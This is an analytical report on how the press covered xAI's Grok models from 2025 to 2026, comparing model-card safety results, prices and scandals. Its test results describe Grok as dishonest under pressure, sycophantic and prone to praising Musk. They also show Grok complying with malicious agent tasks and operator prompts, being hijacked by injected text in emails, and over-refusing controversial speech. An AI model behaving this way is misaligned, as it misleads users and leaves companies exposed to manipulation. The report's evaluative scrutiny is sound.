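Al-Sibai's *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Horrified by Elon Musk's "Reckless" and "Completely Irresponsible"* quotes Boaz Barak, who works on safety at OpenAI, calling xAI's conduct "completely irresponsible". Barak wrote that Grok gave advice on chemical weapons, drugs and suicide methods, and that it was unclear whether xAI had done any safety training. Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the launch without documentation "reckless". He conceded that Google and OpenAI had problems too, but said they at least tested their models before release and reported the findings.

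Both men worked for competitors, as Barak acknowledged, but the absence of a card was easy to confirm. According to *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025), xAI and other developers had promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to disclose their models' capabilities and be open about risk assessments. The claim that xAI had done no testing was weaker, because Dan Hendrycks, who advises the company on safety, replied that it had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, though he gave no results.

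xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is dated 20 August, six weeks after the launch. Franzen had promised to update his article if a card appeared, but the article still describes it as missing. The card gave some support to both sides. Earlier versions of Grok, xAI admitted, had been willing to help with serious crimes. Grok 4 now answered almost none of the harmful requests in xAI's chat tests, even when testers used jailbreaks, though it complied with 14% of malicious tasks in a test of the model as an agent. On a test of troubleshooting in virology laboratories, the API version scored 60% with its safeguards removed, against 22.1% for human experts. This suggests that the researchers were right to ask about biological weapons.

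These results describe the product in August, so they can't show what customers received in July or which tests xAI had run by then. Much of the improvement also came from system prompt instructions, along with filters on requests, so xAI was relying for safety on the same kind of text it had mismanaged on X.

The card also included a political bias test, the part closest to Franzen's worry. xAI asked Grok pairs of mirrored questions, such as whether conservatives are more violent than liberals and the reverse, and had another model judge whether the two answers differed in tone. On a scale from 0 (no bias) to 1 (significant bias), Grok 4 averaged 0.36. In a separate test of honesty under pressure, it contradicted its own beliefs on 43% of questions. Neither test would have detected the stockbroker's problem, in which Grok leaves out bad news about Tesla while keeping an even tone.

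xAI has continued to publish cards. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), dated 12 August 2026, came out in the same month as the model, and five days later the company issued a revision that corrected its results on self-harm and honesty.

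## How did later articles weigh performance and price against Grok's failures?

VentureBeat softened its advice in September 2025, when xAI released a model that cost far less than Grok 4. From then on, VentureBeat mostly advised businesses to test Grok before relying on it.

### Grok 4 Fast, September 2025

VentureBeat considered the new model, Grok 4 Fast, "worth close consideration" despite the "MechaHitler" scandal and Musk's continuing talk of bringing Grok closer to his politics. The main attraction was the price. xAI charged $0.20 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens, compared with $3 and $15 for Grok 4. At those prices, 100,000 conversations that would have cost $750 on Grok 4 cost $35 on Grok 4 Fast. Its scores were only slightly lower. Grok 4 Fast answered 85.7% of the GPQA Diamond science questions correctly by xAI's count, compared with 87.5% for Grok 4.

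Grok 4 Fast made avoiding Grok more expensive than using it. In July, a company that chose o3 or Gemini 2.5 Pro over Grok 4 saved about 40%. If the rivals' prices hadn't changed, either one would now have cost about twelve times as much as Grok 4 Fast.

VentureBeat was also reassured by xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025). In AgentHarm, which asks a model with tools to carry out tasks such as fraud and harassment, Grok 4 Fast complied with 8–10% of requests. In AgentDojo, which uses malicious text to try to hijack an agent mid-task, the attacks succeeded 0–3% of the time. VentureBeat concluded that the model held up "even under adversarial conditions". That is fair for AgentDojo, but xAI ran AgentHarm without jailbreaks, so the 8–10% figure measures only how often Grok complied with undisguised requests.

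VentureBeat praised xAI for publishing tests of deception and political bias in the card but left out the poor results of both, although bias was the subject closest to Franzen's objection in June and July. On xAI's political bias test, Grok 4 Fast scored 0.79 with reasoning on and 0.89 without it, worse than Grok 4's 0.36. Under pressure, it contradicted its own beliefs on 47% of questions with reasoning and 63% without. VentureBeat did pass on the card's most useful advice, which was to keep reasoning on and tell the model to answer truthfully. In xAI's test, an instruction of that kind cut the 47% rate to 21%.

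The first drawback VentureBeat listed was that Grok 4 Fast refused too many requests. SpeechMap, an independent evaluator, measures how often models comply with requests to write controversial speech. Grok 4 had complied 98% of the time, while Grok 4 Fast complied about 77.5% of the time. Norman Mu, an engineer at xAI, called the extra refusals "an unintended side effect" of training against misuse and promised improvements.

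For a buyer, refusing a legitimate request is a fault. A publisher of classroom debates needs speeches both for and against abolishing prisons, so a model that writes only one is no use to it. A safety critic would think first about the people controversial speech might hurt, and could take the 98% compliance rate as a sign that Grok 4 would write almost anything. These views are partly compatible, since a well-behaved model would write both speeches and still refuse to help with a bomb. The compliance rate alone therefore can't show whether the new refusals made Grok safer.

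Buyers also had to consider what their own users might type, because xAI's API documentation set a $0.05 fee for each request that broke its usage guidelines, according to VentureBeat. That fee equals the cost of about 140 of the sample conversations.

None of this explains why the July advice no longer applied. Franzen had objected that Musk meant to decide what Grok treated as fact, and the September article acknowledged that Musk was still making such statements. xAI had fixed a smaller problem, since the Grok 4 Fast model card, unlike Grok 4's, is dated the day of release. Someone other than Franzen may also have written the September article. The most likely explanation is the price. A company can reasonably accept more risk for a twelvefold saving, at least on work its staff will check, but VentureBeat never said it was making this tradeoff.

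### Grok 4.1 and the praise of Musk, November 2025

On 18 November, VentureBeat covered Grok 4.1 favourably. The model had led LMArena, a leaderboard based on people's blind preferences between answers, for a few hours until Google released Gemini 3. VentureBeat also reported that, with reasoning off, Grok 4.1 made things up at a rate of 4.22%, down from 12.09% for Grok 4 Fast.

The article mentioned that xAI had tested the model for sycophancy but gave no result. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) shows that sycophancy had increased. In this test, a user asks a factual question and suggests a wrong answer, for example that sodium bicarbonate contains nitrogen, and a sycophantic model agrees. Grok 4's rate was 7%, while Grok 4.1's was 19% with reasoning and 23% without. Dishonesty under pressure also rose, from 43% to 49% with reasoning and 46% without. The card's text says only that training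 against sycophancy reduces it, so readers had to check the table to find the increase. The Decoder and Gizmodo did report the sycophancy figures, and The Decoder suggested that Grok's greater show of empathy might be connected to them.

VentureBeat made two further mistakes with the card. It reported that xAI's filter missed 0.03% of restricted biology requests, but the card's figure of 0.03 means 3%. The filter missed 20% of them when testers added text designed to get around it. VentureBeat also cited Grok's score of zero on a persuasion test as evidence that Grok resists manipulation, but the test measures how well Grok manipulates another model.

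The card also weakened the September article's case for Grok 4 Fast. VentureBeat had cited the model's zero answer rate on xAI's refusal test as a point in its favour, but xAI admitted that in earlier cards it had mistakenly run the test only on English prompts. With all six languages included, Grok 4.1 answered 5–7% of the harmful requests.

Between 17 and 20 November, users on X found that Grok would praise Musk absurdly, calling him fitter than the basketball player LeBron James, a better quarterback than Peyton Manning and smarter than Albert Einstein. The posts spread just as xAI was opening Grok 4.1 Fast to developers, and Franzen covered both stories in one article for VentureBeat (2025).

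Musk said that "adversarial prompting" had manipulated Grok, meaning that users had worded their questions to get ridiculous answers. Franzen wrote that this left open whether training had also biased the model towards Musk, and whether the API versions differed from the one on X. He had some evidence of bias, because Grok was often far more critical when users put Bill Gates or someone else into an identical prompt. If the wording alone had produced the praise for Musk, Gates should have received it too. But users had chosen which examples to share, and nobody had counted how often the difference appeared.

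Even if Musk was right, his explanation wasn't very reassuring, because a model that gives in easily to users' suggestions is easier to lead into absurd praise. xAI's model card had reported this weakness three days earlier. Franzen didn't cite the card's sycophancy figures, which would have strengthened his case.

Franzen's article still made a strong commercial case for Grok 4.1 Fast. The model cost the same as Grok 4 Fast and scored highest of the listed models on τ²-bench Telecom, which simulates customer-support work with software tools. But xAI was giving developers tools that let Grok search the web, read company documents and run code. Franzen warned that these tools would increase the damage from any bias, since a model that overrates a public figure might also rank search results badly or misread data. He advised businesses to "test, benchmark, and validate rigorously" before trusting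 it with critical work.

A company could follow this advice by making a comparison like the one with Gates. The stockbroker from Franzen's June article could take a hundred pieces of bad news about Tesla, make a second set with the company's name changed to Ford, and compare Grok's summaries of the two sets. If Grok kept dropping the worst details only from the Tesla set, the broker would have found the bias that Franzen feared. The broker would need to repeat the test after each Grok update.

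### Business plans and the image scandal, January 2026

xAI introduced Grok Business and Grok Enterprise while users on X were having Grok edit photographs of real women into sexualised images. Some of the images showed children. VentureBeat traced the problem to May 2025 and reported that it had grown much worse by late December. The Grok account appeared to apologise on 1 January for an image of two underage girls, then hours later denied that any such image had existed. Neither post is good evidence, for the same reason that Grok's remarks about its own instructions were not.

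VentureBeat's only figure for the scale came from posts claiming that Grok had made more than 80 million images since late December, but that figure included images that weren't sexualised. Independent testing later that month gave a better idea of how weak the safeguards were. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, tested Grok's app, website and X account for its *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) and rated the overall risk "Unacceptable". Robbie Torney, who heads its AI assessments, described explicit material as "pervasive" and said that Kids Mode did not work. According to Common Sense Media, he also criticised xAI for responding to the images by putting the feature behind a paywall instead of removing it.

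xAI offered large customers an extra called Enterprise Vault, which keeps a company's data on systems separate from the consumer service, encrypts it and lets the company hold the keys. VentureBeat accepted that this isolation appeared sound, and it is valuable to a bank or hospital that worries about leaks. However, it has no effect on what the model writes, so Grok could still invent an exclusion when summarising an insurance policy.

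VentureBeat argued that the real issue for many buyers was "optics", because the scandals of the bot on X would attach to any brand that used Grok, even though the bot looked like a separate product. This is plausible for a firm that only wants its accountants to search spreadsheets. That work doesn't involve generating undressed images of people, so the firm's main worry would be a bad headline.

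For other buyers, it understates the problem. A company that lets the public upload photographs to a Grok product needs to know what the model will do with them. All customers also depend on xAI's judgement about what to release and how quickly to withdraw it, and the paywall was evidence about that judgement. The article partly acknowledged this by calling for clearer moderation policies and visible commitments to prevent harm. Franzen or his colleague asked xAI for assurances against misuse and had received no answer by publication.

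### Does the bot on X predict the API model?

All of these articles rely on Grok's behaviour in public as evidence of how it would behave inside a company's software. But two Grok products can share the same weights and have different system prompts, tools and filters.

xAI's documents show that they have shared a model at least once. According to the Grok 4 Fast card, X used that model on its platform, while API customers got it with the fixed safety prompt and filters. VentureBeat's description of the bot as "totally separate" therefore went too far, at least for that model. At other times they have differed. When xAI released Grok 4.6 in August 2026, it made the model available through the API first and planned to add it to X later, according to xAI. A scandal on X that week would have involved an older model.

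Grok's remarks about South Africa came from the bot's prompt, so they were a poor guide to how the API would behave. The sexualised images required an image tool, which a company using Grok only for text does not have. Grok's general tendency to agree with users, or to drop its safeguards under pressure, is much more likely to come from training and to affect every product built on the same weights.

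The best direct evidence on this comes from Microsoft, which sells Grok to its cloud customers. For Grok 4 Fast, Microsoft had mostly repeated xAI's safety results and recommended monitoring and human oversight in high-risk uses, but it tested the next model, Grok 4.1 Fast, itself. Its catalogue entry for the non-reasoning version, *grok-4-1-fast-non-reasoning*, describes the model as "less safe than other models" that Microsoft had evaluated and offered in the same range. The model was more likely to produce hateful, sexual or violent content and content glorifying self-harm, and jailbreaks succeeded significantly more often.

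Microsoft requires customers to add safety instructions and its own content filter, and warns that these will probably not remove all the risks. The warning is more credible because Microsoft has little reason to disparage a model it sells. It also concerns much more than public image, since it applies to the model that businesses were renting. But Microsoft's finding doesn't cover flattery of Musk or political slant, so it can't show that those faults reached the API.

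Later xAI results suggest that prompts may have come to matter more. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) describes an audit in which the operator's system prompt encouraged misuse. Grok 4 complied in 16% of cases, Grok 4.1 in 20% and Grok 4.20 in 32%. xAI attributed the rise to better instruction-following. A model that follows its operator more closely is more useful to an honest business, but it does more damage when someone writes a bad prompt, as xAI's staff had done on X. The bot on X is therefore a weaker guide to how a customer's product, with its own prompt, will behave.

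### Grok 4.3 and xAI's safety record since

By the time of Grok 4.3, around May 2026, xAI was again selling Grok mostly on price. VentureBeat's article, reposted elsewhere as *xAI launches Grok 4.3 at an aggressively low price*, opened by saying that all ten of Musk's original cofounders had left and that many competitors had overtaken Grok on performance. The Decoder gave the price as $1.25 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens, and described the benchmark scores as mid-tier. The 100,000 sample conversations would have cost $200, plus the reasoning tokens, which xAI bills as output. That was cheaper than Grok 4 but almost six times the price of Grok 4.1 Fast.

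xAI's own tests show no steady improvement in safety over this period. The ranges in the table cover different modes of the same model, such as with and without reasoning.

| Test (lower is better) | Grok 4 | Grok 4 Fast | Grok 4.1 | Grok 4.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Going along with malicious agent tasks | 14% | 8–10% | 4–14% | 30% |
| Dishonesty under pressure | 43% | 47–63% | 46–49% | 27% |
| Giving in to a user's wrong answer | 7% | 10–13% | 19–23% | 3–4% |
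| Political bias, from 0 to 1 | 0.36 | 0.79–0.89 | Not reported | Not reported |

Grok 4.20, from April 2026, was more honest and less sycophantic than Grok 4.1. But when it acted as an agent, 33% of hijacking attempts succeeded, compared with 0–3% for Grok 4 Fast. Part of the gap may be due to the safety prompt xAI used when testing Grok 4 Fast. Even so, the hijacking rate is probably the most important number in any of the cards for a company whose agent reads email from strangers, since an email could contain hidden instructions to forward private files. xAI nevertheless concluded that Grok 4.20 posed no significantly greater risk than earlier models.

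xAI has also been inconsistent about publishing documentation on time. Park (2026) reported in *SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6* that xAI launched Grok 4.5 in July without a model card, a year after it had done the same with Grok 4. SpaceXAI has since published the *Grok 4.5 Model Card*, which includes a section on "epistemic bias". The Grok 4.6 card has no such section, so a buyer who shares Franzen's original worry lacks that measurement for the later model.

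The Grok 4.6 results look far better than the older ones. Grok complied with 0.93% of harmful requests and with none involving child sexual abuse, and it gave in to users' wrong answers 0.04% of the time. Some of these figures can't be compared with the older ones because xAI changed the tests. The dishonesty test, for example, no longer counts obvious role-play as lying. Even on this version, dishonesty rose from 0.67% for Grok 4.5 to 1.9%, and compliance on StrongREJECT, a set of jailbreak tests, rose from 1.5% to 3.9%. The card reports no successor to the hijacking test that Grok 4.20 did badly on. Some filters operate only on certain products, according to the card, so a buyer would have to ask which ones protect the API.

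In September 2026, xAI replaced these safeguards. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) advertises an "entirely new safeguard stack" and calls the model the strongest the company has tested at refusing harmful requests and resisting jailbreaks. Grok 4.7 costs the same as Grok 4.6, at $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens, or $380 for the sample conversations. A business that followed VentureBeat's advice and tested Grok 4.6 in August would have had to repeat its tests within six weeks.
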